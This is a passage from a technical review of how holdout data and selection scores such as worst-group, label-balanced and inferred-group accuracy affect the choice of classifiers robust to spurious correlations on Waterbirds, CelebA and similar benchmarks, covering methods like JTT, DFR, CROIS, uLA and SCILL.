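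Group subsampling lost little accuracy without early stopping and strong weight decay. As in the linear models discussed earlier, discarding data changes the classifier that long training approaches, whereas reweighting changes only the path to it. On Waterbirds, group subsampling keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 of the original 4,795, so the background carries no information about the label.

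Idrissi and colleagues also observe that stopping a reweighted run early has much the same effect as subsampling. A group-balanced sampler repeats small groups many times before it has gone through the large ones. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, it has on average seen

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

different examples. The best group-reweighted model on Waterbirds came from epoch 3. If an epoch has as many draws as the training set has images, the sampler had by then drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times, but had not yet reached about a third of the landbirds on land.

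Even group subsampling lost 10.4 points when its models were selected by average accuracy. Balanced training data made long training safer, but average accuracy was still a poor guide for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

### What "average" meant on Waterbirds

A plain average on the official Waterbirds holdout is already an unbiased score. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used this average for selection or weighted the groups by their shares of the training data.

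The results are easier to explain if validation accuracy was averaged with training weights. The JTT model selected by worst-group accuracy had at least 86.7% accuracy on every test group, so its average is at least 86.7% under any weighting. If validation and test accuracies are similar, a model with 62.5% accuracy on landbirds on water can have a plain average of at most 85.4%, so it would not have been selected. A model with 62.5% accuracy on waterbirds on land could have been selected, but only if its accuracy on landbirds on water was at least 76.5%. With training weights, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the score, so a model can easily be selected despite doing badly on both.

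CelebA's official holdout is in-distribution, so JTT's 41-point loss on CelebA clearly comes from selecting by in-distribution average accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made the Waterbirds holdout in-distribution too, by reweighting it to match the group shares in the training data. The JTT setting they selected by average accuracy had worst-group accuracy about a quarter lower than the best setting's.

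Idrissi and colleagues report the accuracy lost to average selection only as a mean over the four datasets. If they used a plain average on Waterbirds and lost almost no accuracy there, the mean loss on the other three datasets must have been a third larger than the mean in the table, or about 21 points for ordinary training.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) compares seven methods, choosing settings and stopping times once by worst-group accuracy and once by label-balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class. Label-balanced accuracy requires no group labels, but on the official Waterbirds holdout it equals group-balanced accuracy, because each class is split evenly between the backgrounds. On CelebA, in contrast, blond men make up only 6% of the blond class and therefore 3% of the label-balanced score.

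Three of the methods are ordinary training, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC). CNC infers groups, then trains the network to represent examples with the same label similarly across those groups. The other four are loss functions that discourage the model from being much more confident on some examples than on others. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, first with worst-group selection and then with label-balanced selection.

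| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8%, 69.1% | 72.8%, 57.5% | 60.1%, 60.7% |
| CNC | 68.0%, 60.0% | 81.1%, 67.8% | 68.8%, 61.4% |
| JTT | 71.7%, 71.7% | 75.2%, 53.3% | 69.9%, 53.4% |
| Four confidence-limiting losses, mean | 78.3%, 76.5% | 81.2%, 73.0% | 68.9%, 66.6% |

Compared with selection by worst-group accuracy, label-balanced selection lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on CivilComments and 11.9 on CelebA, averaged over all seven methods. For JTT, accuracy did not fall on Waterbirds but fell 22 points on CelebA. Each result is a mean of only two runs, and the datasets differ in more than their holdouts. Still, on Waterbirds, the only dataset with an unbiased holdout, label-balanced selection chose models almost as good as those chosen by worst-group accuracy, without using group labels.

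### When a new score can replace new data

These experiments change the score computed on a holdout but keep the same examples. Whether the results also apply to switching from an in-distribution holdout to a balanced one depends on the group labels and the number of minority examples.

With group labels, a developer can compute group-balanced accuracy on either kind of holdout. The two estimates measure the same quantity if every group has some examples and examples from the same group look alike in both sets, but they differ in precision. For a group with $n$ examples, the standard error of an accuracy $A$ is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. If a model classifies 73% of waterbirds on land correctly, the standard error is about 4 points with the 133 such images in the official holdout, but about 12 points with the 14 that an in-distribution holdout of the same size would contain.

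Choosing the best of many scores makes the problem worse, because the highest score may be due to luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a search in which the holdout had only two minority examples. A model that gets half the minority right will classify both correctly a quarter of the time. Among 16 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one classifies both correctly is 99%. In one of the study's CelebA experiments, test performance was highest when a method's setting $l$ was 6, but group-balanced validation accuracy peaked at $l = 1$, so the researchers selected a worse model.

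Computing group-balanced accuracy on an in-distribution holdout requires group labels, but a plain average is enough on a holdout with groups of equal size. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tests partial labelling on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its selection score combines average accuracy on the whole holdout with worst-group accuracy on the labelled part, and gives worst-group accuracy more weight as the labelled share grows. All the methods it compares improved as that share increased, so a partly labelled holdout can still be useful.

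### How much of the loss comes from stopping

Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues selected the epoch together with the other settings, so their results do not show how much a bad stopping time costs by itself. Let $W(\gamma, e)$ be the worst-group accuracy of a model trained with settings $\gamma$ for $e$ epochs. Suppose that average accuracy selects $(\gamma_a, e_a)$, worst-group accuracy selects $(\gamma_w, e_w)$, and $e^\star$ is the best epoch in the run with settings $\gamma_a$. The total loss then has two parts:

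$$W(\gamma_w, e_w) - W(\gamma_a, e_a) = \underbrace{W(\gamma_w, e_w) - W(\gamma_a, e^\star)}_{\text{wrong settings}} + \underbrace{W(\gamma_a, e^\star) - W(\gamma_a, e_a)}_{\text{wrong epoch}}.$$

Apart from noise, neither part can be negative, so the total is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by stopping at the wrong epoch in that run. For JTT on CelebA, that loss could be anywhere from 0 to 41 points. The limit applies only to the run selected by average accuracy, and the loss could be larger in another run.

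The other settings can account for large differences. Liu and colleagues chose from three fixed pairs of learning rate and weight penalty. On Waterbirds, the pair with the weakest penalty had a learning rate a hundred times higher than the pair with the strongest. When selecting by average accuracy led to a weaker penalty and more epochs, at least the learning rate changed as well.

Results for ordinary training also vary widely between studies that used the same network (a pretrained ResNet-50) and the same selection score. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 models on five image datasets for *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, and the table includes figures from that paper.

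| Worst-group accuracy of ordinary training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% |

All four studies selected by worst-group validation accuracy, yet their results differ by up to 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Much of this difference probably comes from the range of settings they searched. Idrissi and colleagues' best CelebA model used a learning rate of 0.0001 with a weight decay of 0.1, a pair that Liu and colleagues did not try. With the wider search, JTT reached 85.6% on Waterbirds and lost its 14-point advantage over ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy.

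The best epoch itself depends on the other settings. For Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues report the best model for each method and the average stopping epoch of its five best combinations of settings:

| Method | Best epoch | Learning rate | Weight decay | Mean epoch of the five best settings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 257 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 208 (108) |
| Group subsampling | 175 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 192 (45) |
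| Group DRO | 6 | 0.00001 | 1 | 23 (27) |
| Group reweighting | 3 | 0.00001 | 1 | 89 (101) |

The best reweighted and ordinary models came from very different epochs, but they also used different learning rates and weight decays. With other settings, reweighted models from much later epochs did nearly as well, and the five best combinations of settings all had worst-group accuracies between 85.4% and 87.6%. On CelebA, the best reweighted model came from about epoch 6 of 60 and the best ordinary one from about epoch 40. Reweighted training therefore tends to peak earlier, but a developer can't reuse a stopping time with different settings.

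Group subsampling lost 1.5 points of accuracy when both early stopping and stronger weight decay were ruled out, so ruling out early stopping alone can't have lowered its accuracy by more than that on average. Most of the 10.4 points it lost under average selection therefore probably came from the choice of other settings. A developer using this method could train to the end instead of selecting an epoch.

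The short and long runs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* come closer to isolating the effect of stopping time, because each pair of runs used the same settings. The image models had a constant learning rate, so a one-epoch run is equivalent to the first checkpoint of a long run, apart from random variation. With group DRO, choosing the wrong one of two checkpoints can therefore lower accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. The 11-point drop on MultiNLI is harder to interpret because the learning rate fell linearly during training, so a three-epoch run would have ended at a lower learning rate than a 20-epoch run had reached after three epochs.

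The large losses with group DRO don't carry over to ordinary training, for which average accuracy favoured the better run on both image datasets.

Liu and colleagues separately varied $T$, the length of JTT's first stage. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and fell when $T$ was much shorter or longer. This shows that JTT is sensitive to when the first network stops training, not to which checkpoint of the final model the developer keeps.

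Choosing $T$ by the final model's accuracy also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate requires training a second model. Joshi and colleagues estimate that selection takes about 100 times as much compute for methods that infer groups as for other methods. They found that how accurately a method infers the groups in a labelled holdout, which takes less compute to measure, correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy.

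Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains the first network until it converges, which avoids the need to choose a first-stage epoch. The method then applies a fixed perturbation to the training inputs and selects the examples whose predictions change, since a network's predictions change more easily on examples it has fitted individually. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

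Directly measuring how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong epoch would require saving every checkpoint of a run and selecting once by in-distribution average accuracy and once by an unbiased score. Apicella and colleagues did something similar by applying different scores and stopping rules to the same recorded runs, but their data had no planted spurious correlation. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues reports such a comparison within single runs.

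## Building an unbiased holdout: attributes, size and permitted uses

Scoring a model fairly requires examples in which the spurious correlation fails, and an ordinary dataset has few. A developer can collect more, give extra weight to those in an ordinary holdout, or make new ones.

### Collecting, reweighting and making examples

The most direct method is to collect validation data in which the attribute is independent of the label, such as equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water. This was easy for the Waterbirds dataset because its images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. With real photographs, the developer has to find examples of the rare combinations, and these must resemble the images the model will be used on. If most of the photographs of waterbirds on land come from one zoo, its paths and fences can become a new shortcut.

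Blond men make up about 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so finding 400 of them by random search means checking about 47,000 photographs. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* suggests filtering by label first. A developer who already has the hair-colour labels would then need to check only about 7,000 photographs of blond people.

Reweighting requires only group labels for an ordinary holdout, not new examples, but it assumes that every group occurs in that holdout. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether a breast MRI slice shows a tumour. In one experiment, every tumour slice in the training set and holdout came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength, and every slice without a tumour came from a scanner with a different one. Two of the four combinations of tumour status and field strength therefore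 had no examples.

Won and colleagues tried several optimisers, learning rates and weight decays, and kept the models with the highest validation accuracy. Two types of network scored 99% on the holdout, but 52% and 55% on test data from randomly chosen patients. In ten repetitions with different patients, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few epochs while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Reweighting the holdout examples could not have revealed the problem, because they included no tumour slices from the second type of scanner.

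Developers can fill an empty group by creating counterexamples, as the HANS templates do for word overlap without entailment. The developers must know the correct label of each new example, and the examples must be realistic enough for the score to hold on real data. Two sets of counterexamples can also give very different results. For example, BERT learned the pattern in HANS much more easily than the one in PAWS.

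For images, a generative model can do the editing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered only the shortcut, and the method adds the edited image to the dataset with its original label. In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data served as the expert.

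The method used these images for both training and validation. On artificial images of squares, where background brightness was the shortcut, it raised group-balanced test accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. On one version of a task with tissue images from two hospitals, accuracy stayed at 75.4%. The edited tissue images looked plausible, but the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images takes medical expertise.

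### How many minority examples are enough

The number of minority examples largely determines how precise a balanced score is. Take an in-distribution holdout of 1,000 examples, 50 of them from the minority. If a checkpoint classifies 80% of the minority correctly, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

The balanced score averages the majority and minority accuracies. If the variance per example is the same in both, the score is as precise as one from an evenly split holdout of

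$$n_{\text{eff}} = 4\,n\,q(1-q)$$

examples, where $n$ is the size of the holdout and $q$ is the majority's share. Here that is $4 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 190$. With a 99% majority it would be about 40.

For $k$ groups with $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the corresponding formula is $n_{\text{eff}} = k^2 / \sum_g (1/n_g)$. CelebA's official holdout of 19,867 images is equivalent to about 2,600 evenly split images. The official Waterbirds holdout of 1,199 images is equivalent to about 830, whereas an in-distribution holdout of the same size would be equivalent to about 160.

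Estimating a group's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 400 examples from that group if its accuracy is 80%. If the group makes up 5% of the data, the developer needs a random sample of about 8,000 examples and must label the group of each one.

These formulas assume independent examples. In Won and colleagues' field-strength experiment, the holdout has 3,576 slices from 150 patients, or about 24 slices per patient. If a model's successes on slices from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the holdout would give about the same precision as 290 independent slices. Precision would then depend more on the number of patients than on the number of images.

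Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is more precise than you would expect from their separate standard errors, because only the examples that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one of two similar checkpoints is right on 10% of the 50 minority examples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, compared with 8 points if the checkpoints had been scored on separate samples.

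### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

When early stopping compares many checkpoints, luck also inflates the highest score. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true minority accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 50 minority examples with independent errors. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 90% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, but searching over training settings as well adds more candidates and so more chances for a lucky score.

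Measured worst-group accuracy can also be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If two groups of 25 examples both have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of their two measured accuracies averages about 75.5%.

How much the noise harms selection depends on how different the candidates really are. If true accuracies and measurement errors are both roughly normal, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, picking the highest score captures on average a share

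$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

of the improvement that perfect knowledge would give. With $\sigma = 5.7$ and true accuracies that vary by only 3 points, the share is 47%. The best-scoring of 20 candidates would then look 12 points better than average but really be 2.6 points better. If the true accuracies vary by 15 points, the share is 93%. A small holdout can therefore be enough to reject bad training settings but too noisy to choose between neighbouring epochs.

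This may explain why JTT still worked with very small holdouts. Liu and colleagues cut the official holdouts to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size, then tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on each smaller holdout. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Holdout size | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
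| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

According to the caption in *Just Train Twice*, the drop at one twentieth of the holdout occurs on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds holdout is 119 images, and a twentieth of CelebA's is 993. If the groups kept their proportions, these subsets contained about 13 waterbirds on land and 9 blond men, respectively. Even nine images of blond men could help rule out a poor model, though, because the candidates differed widely. On CelebA, the model selected by average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 40.6%.

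The result for 119 images should not be applied to in-distribution data, because the official Waterbirds holdout is unbiased. An in-distribution sample of that size would contain only one or two waterbirds on land. The CelebA holdout is in-distribution, so its results are better evidence, but the paper reports one figure for each size with no measure of variation.

### When the minority is too small to select on

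The reproducibility study had even fewer examples and more settings to choose from. Most of its holdouts had 200 images, with two from each minority group. In the datasets with two minority groups, classifying one more minority image correctly raised the group-balanced score by 12.5 points. By the formula above, such a holdout is about as precise as one with 16 images split evenly among the groups.

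The corrected models consistently scored higher on validation data than on test data. Validation scores still helped identify good models on the simple artificial squares, but sometimes failed to on photographs of faces, probably because two pictures cannot represent the variety within a group. The researchers also suggest that group DRO gave steadier results than some methods with more potential because it had few settings to tune, which left fewer chances to select a model that scored well by chance.

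The study's Follicles dataset is larger, with 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The model must tell an early stage of development from a later one, and follicle size is the shortcut. The holdout has about 150 images, probably with one to two dozen in its smallest group, though the paper's group counts are inconsistent.

One correction method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes a model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut. When the researchers used the true group labels, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably in test accuracy, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. The model with the highest validation score still did best on the test data, with a group-balanced accuracy of 79.8%, up from 72.5% before correction. With guessed group labels, selection was essentially arbitrary, and the chosen model scored 68.8%.

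Selection worked less well for a related method, P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal features. With true labels, the selected model scored 76.6% on the test data, while changing one setting would have given 81.1%. The Follicles test set is also small, so this 4.5-point gap could be partly chance. A dozen or two minority examples can usefully guide selection but are too few to settle close comparisons.

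### Which attributes to balance

A holdout is unbiased only with respect to attributes someone has named and recorded. If a developer balances the birds' backgrounds but one camera took most of the waterbird photographs, a checkpoint that relies on traces of that camera in the images can still score well on the holdout.

The most important attribute may not be obvious. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 features of patients, scanners and images. Networks relied almost completely on magnetic field strength and on whether an image was upside down. When they linked the label to ethnicity or menopausal status instead, test accuracy stayed around 70%, and linking it to type of surgery caused no drop from validation to test. People can't tell the two field strengths apart by looking at the images, so an annotator would not have noticed the strongest shortcut without the scanner records.

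Differences in accuracy between groups can also point to the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not fix this. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and electrode wires, which the model used to predict disease. Balancing the test data by these objects made accuracy equal for both sexes.

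Alloula and colleagues recreated the situation with digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. In each dataset, a shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples with one value of a second attribute and 80% of examples with the other. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the second attribute was sex. An ordinary model's validation accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes, so sex would look like the attribute to correct for.

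Balancing the holdout by sex would not affect the shortcut, because the two sexes were already equally common. The shortcut would still match the label in 87.5% of the examples, so a 1-point gain on the majority would still cancel a 7-point loss on the minority.

The experiments tested group DRO and group reweighting with several choices of groups. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies for the second attribute on unbiased test data, averaged over the two methods.

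| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% |

Grouping by the shortcut and label reduced the disparity between the second attribute's groups more than grouping by the second attribute itself did. Random groups generally produced worse models than ordinary training. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference, and assigning more than 10% of examples to the wrong group reduced the benefit but did not remove it.

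Most of these results concern groups used in training, so they are only indirect evidence for the same conclusion about holdouts. Alloula and colleagues also tested JTT, which uses group labels only to select a model, and again found that success depended on the choice of groups.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied images with several shortcuts and found that reducing a model's reliance on one often increased its reliance on others. Such a model would score better on a holdout balanced for only the first shortcut, even though it relies more on the others.

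The amount of data needed to balance several attributes jointly grows quickly with the number of attributes. Two labels and two binary attributes already make eight groups. If each attribute matches the label 95% of the time, and mismatches are independent, both attributes mismatch the label in only 0.25% of cases. A random holdout of 1,000 would have two or three such examples across both labels. A developer who suspects many shortcuts may need to collect targeted examples for the most plausible ones, because reweighting a random holdout would put enormous weight on a few images.

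### Choosing a checkpoint or training the last layer

Practitioners can also use group-labelled examples to train part of the model instead of to choose a checkpoint. Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with an ordinary trained network and refits only its last layer on group-balanced data. The idea is that the network has learned to recognise the core feature, but its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious one.

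*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes how the original version of last-layer retraining splits the holdout in half. For training, the method keeps every example of the smallest group in one half and discards examples from the others until all groups are equally large. It then fits a logistic regression to the network's internal features and averages the results over ten such subsets. It uses the other half to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights.

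LaBonte and colleagues compared ways of sampling the examples for the last layer. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. For the ordinary network in the first row, they added the same half of the holdout to its training data and balanced the classes.

| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, not refitted | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
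| Refitted, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refitted, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refitted, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Once the classes were balanced, group labels gave no further improvement on Waterbirds, because its holdout already splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. On CelebA they added 13 points. On MultiNLI, group-balanced refitting improved only slightly on the ordinary network, and refitting without group labels made results worse.

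A few dozen examples from the rarest group can substantially improve worst-group accuracy. In a separate CelebA experiment, LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on 92 images from each group and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. They then replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total the same. With 23 blond men left, worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, which kept about three quarters of the gain over an ordinary network. With two or three, it was 61.1%.

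The examples used for refitting should be new to the network. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* tests this with CROIS, a method that refits the last layer using group DRO. Refitting on 30% of the training data, held out from the first stage, gave worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. Refitting on data the network had already seen gave 75.2% and 69.2%. A network has almost no loss on examples it has memorised, so refitting on them has little to correct, and its internal features for them may not resemble those of new examples from the same group.

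The reproducibility study had this problem with DFR. With no spare data, it refitted the last layer on 32 training images, eight per group. Most networks already classified all 32 correctly, so the images provided little training signal for refitting. DFR did better on Follicles, where there were 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Group-balanced test accuracy on Follicles rose from 72.5% to 82.7%.

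The CROIS paper also compares CROIS with JTT on worst-group test accuracy when only part of the official holdout has group labels. JTT uses the labels only for selection, while CROIS uses some to refit the last layer and the rest for selection.

| Share of holdout with group labels | JTT, Waterbirds | CROIS, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA | CROIS, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 81.1% | 89.6% |
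| 10% | 86.9% | 88.2% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 87.3% |

CROIS did better in every case, but this is not a controlled test of how to use the labels, because CROIS and JTT train their networks differently and the JTT figures come from earlier work. A fairer test would train one network, save its checkpoints, and compare two uses of the same labelled examples, choosing a checkpoint and refitting the last layer of a checkpoint chosen without group labels.

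When group labels are extremely scarce, using them to select settings may be better than training on them. SELF, a method from LaBonte and colleagues, fine-tunes the last layer on examples chosen without group labels and uses group labels only to select settings. As the researchers reduced the number of group labels, down to 1% of those available (6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA), SELF retained more of its accuracy than DFR did.

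Refitting the last layer also makes the choice of checkpoint matter less. CROIS selects its first-stage network by average accuracy, and in its experiments higher average accuracy generally went with better worst-group accuracy after refitting. An in-distribution holdout may therefore be good enough for early stopping, which leaves the balanced examples for the last layer. This depends on the network having learned the core feature. Higher in-distribution accuracy does not guarantee that it has, as Ye and colleagues showed in an experiment with flipped labels where ordinary training made a pretrained network's features worse.

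### Keeping a separate test set

If a developer uses a dataset to choose a model, the same data cannot give a fair estimate of that model's robustness, because luck inflates the highest score. When Chang and colleagues used half of their questions to select a checkpoint from their fine-tuning runs, its advantage almost disappeared on the remaining questions. Examples used to refit the last layer cannot give a fair estimate either, since the model has been fitted to them directly.

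Repeated selection can also tailor a method to the way a test set was built. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about images in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. It was meant to penalise models that guess from the question alone. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers had been using the test set to select their models, and that most published methods relied on knowing how the benchmark had been constructed. If "no" was the usual answer in training, for example, a method could do well by mostly answering "yes". A method that generated answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question. High scores on VQA-CP therefore did not show that a model understood the images.

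The same problem can arise with a holdout that reverses a correlation instead of removing it. In Colored MNIST's test environment, where colour usually points to the wrong label, a model that predicts the opposite of the label colour suggests would score 90%, but it would score only 50% on balanced data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited how often a method could use test-environment data, which reduces this tailoring, but the data used for selection is still not a fresh test.

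If a developer splits 50 minority examples evenly between selection and testing, the minority accuracy measured on each half has a standard error of about 8 points. The developer can recover some precision by selecting on one half and testing on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two test scores. This average estimates how well the selection procedure works, though the two halves may select different checkpoints. If the developer instead fixes the training settings and stopping time in advance, no selection is needed and all 50 examples can be used for testing.

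## Choosing a checkpoint without group labels

Developers often have task labels but no record of the spurious attribute, so they cannot compute a group-balanced score. Instead, they usually guess which group each holdout example belongs to and compute group-balanced or worst-group accuracy on the guessed groups. Most methods make these guesses with a model that relies on the shortcut, because the examples it gets wrong probably go against the correlation.

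The guesses can be quite inaccurate and still help. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the examples in the guessed minority are true minority examples, and a share $\rho$ of those in the guessed majority. The mean of the accuracies on the two guessed groups then gives the true minority a weight of

$$w = \frac{\pi + \rho}{2},$$

and the exchange rate between majority and minority accuracy is $(1-w)/w$. In a holdout with a 95% majority, random guesses leave the rate at 19, and perfect guesses lower it to 1. Guesses that find 80% of the minority but also include 5% of the majority lower it to about 3.3, even though most of the guessed minority is then wrong. In the invented run with three checkpoints, any rate below 6 was enough to choose epoch 10 over epoch 30.

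This calculation assumes that a checkpoint does equally well on the minority examples that were guessed correctly and on those that were missed. That is often untrue, because the examples a biased model gets wrong also tend to be hard for other models.

### Guessing from a biased classifier's predictions

Tsirigotis and colleagues developed uLA, which trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses it both to train and to select the final model. It needs only images and task labels, and has three main steps:

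1. Train a network on the images without their labels, using a self-supervised method that teaches it to recognise two altered versions of the same image. For Waterbirds, the researchers used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead.
2. Freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using the task labels. This is the biased classifier.
3. Sort the holdout examples into cells by true label $y$ and biased prediction $b$, and measure each checkpoint's accuracy in every cell.

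With $K$ labels, the selection score is

$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y=1}^{K} \sum_{b=1}^{K} \text{accuracy on } S_{y,b},$$

where $S_{y,b}$ contains the holdout examples with true label $y$ and biased prediction $b$. The table applies this to invented cell sizes, with the accuracies of epochs 3 and 10 from the earlier example.

| True label | Biased prediction | Examples | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
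| landbird | landbird | 720 | 99% | 97% |
| landbird | waterbird | 30 | 40% | 70% |
| waterbird | landbird | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| waterbird | waterbird | 230 | 99% | 97% |
| Average accuracy | | 1,000 | 96.05% | 95.65% |
| Mean over cells | | | 69.5% | 83.5% |

Epoch 3 has the higher average accuracy, but epoch 10 has the higher mean cell accuracy. A worst-group version uses the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean. The researchers found it more suitable for tasks with few classes and used it on Waterbirds and CelebA.

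uLA also uses the biased predictions in training. It adjusts the network's outputs by how often each label occurs with each biased prediction, so the network has to learn what the biased classifier misses. The final model reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. An earlier method without group labels, by Bardenhagen and colleagues, reached 78.5% and 78.9%. Because uLA changes both training and selection, these results don't show how good the selection score is by itself.

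A more direct test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the training images go against the spurious correlation. Across training runs with different settings, the selection score had a correlation of 0.82 with group-balanced test accuracy when it was computed with a linear classifier on frozen features. The correlation was 0.69 when the score was computed with a biased network trained end to end on the labels, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that such a network may fit the whole training set, which reduces the score to in-distribution accuracy. A linear classifier on frozen features is less able to fit the whole set.

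The number of cells also grows with the square of the number of classes. With ten classes there are 100 cells, and 90 of them contain only examples that the biased classifier got wrong. If the classifier gets 5% of a 5,000-example holdout wrong, those 90 cells average fewer than three examples each.

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) describes another way to obtain biased predictions. It trains twin classifiers on separate random halves of the training data. Each twin learns to imitate the confident mistakes its sibling makes on data the sibling has not trained on, which makes both more biased. A formula based on their mistakes then assigns a group to every training and validation example. XRM uses the number of imitated mistakes to choose the twins' settings, so this choice needs no group labels either.

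### Inferring environments

Invariant learning, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' method, compares several environments, such as different hospitals. When developers don't know the environments, they can infer them by splitting the data into groups that differ in how a biased model's predictions relate to the label. EIIL, a widely used method, searches for the split that maximizes this difference, and tends to separate majority from minority examples.

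Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, show that this split can hide a second shortcut. Their method, SCILL, repeatedly divides the data according to the biased model's output until the output carries little information about the label within each group. It then reweights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions.

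The paper also compares selection methods. Training environments validation (TEV) takes a method that selects models on validation data from known environments and applies it to inferred groups. The comparison used handwritten digits with two shortcuts, a colour that matches the label 90% of the time and a patch that matches it 70% of the time. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognises the digits perfectly would score about 75%. The table shows accuracy on test data with neither correlation for models trained with the invariance penalty from *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

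| Groups used | Selected in-distribution | Selected by TEV | Selected on test-like data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| True majority and minority | 50.7% | 50.7% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with a perfect shortcut predictor | 61.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% |

TEV chose models as good as those chosen on test-like data when it used SCILL's groups, but with EIIL's groups it was hardly better than in-distribution accuracy. Even the true majority–minority split did not help. Chen and colleagues prove that in a similar setting, a model trained to be invariant across the majority and minority still relies on the weaker shortcut. Identifying the examples that go against the main correlation may therefore not be enough when there are several shortcuts.

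On HANS, the word-overlap test, the choice of checkpoint selection method mattered much less. SCILL with the same penalty scored 69.1% when selected in-distribution, 69.8% with TEV and 68.7% with test-like data. Results varied by one to two points between runs.

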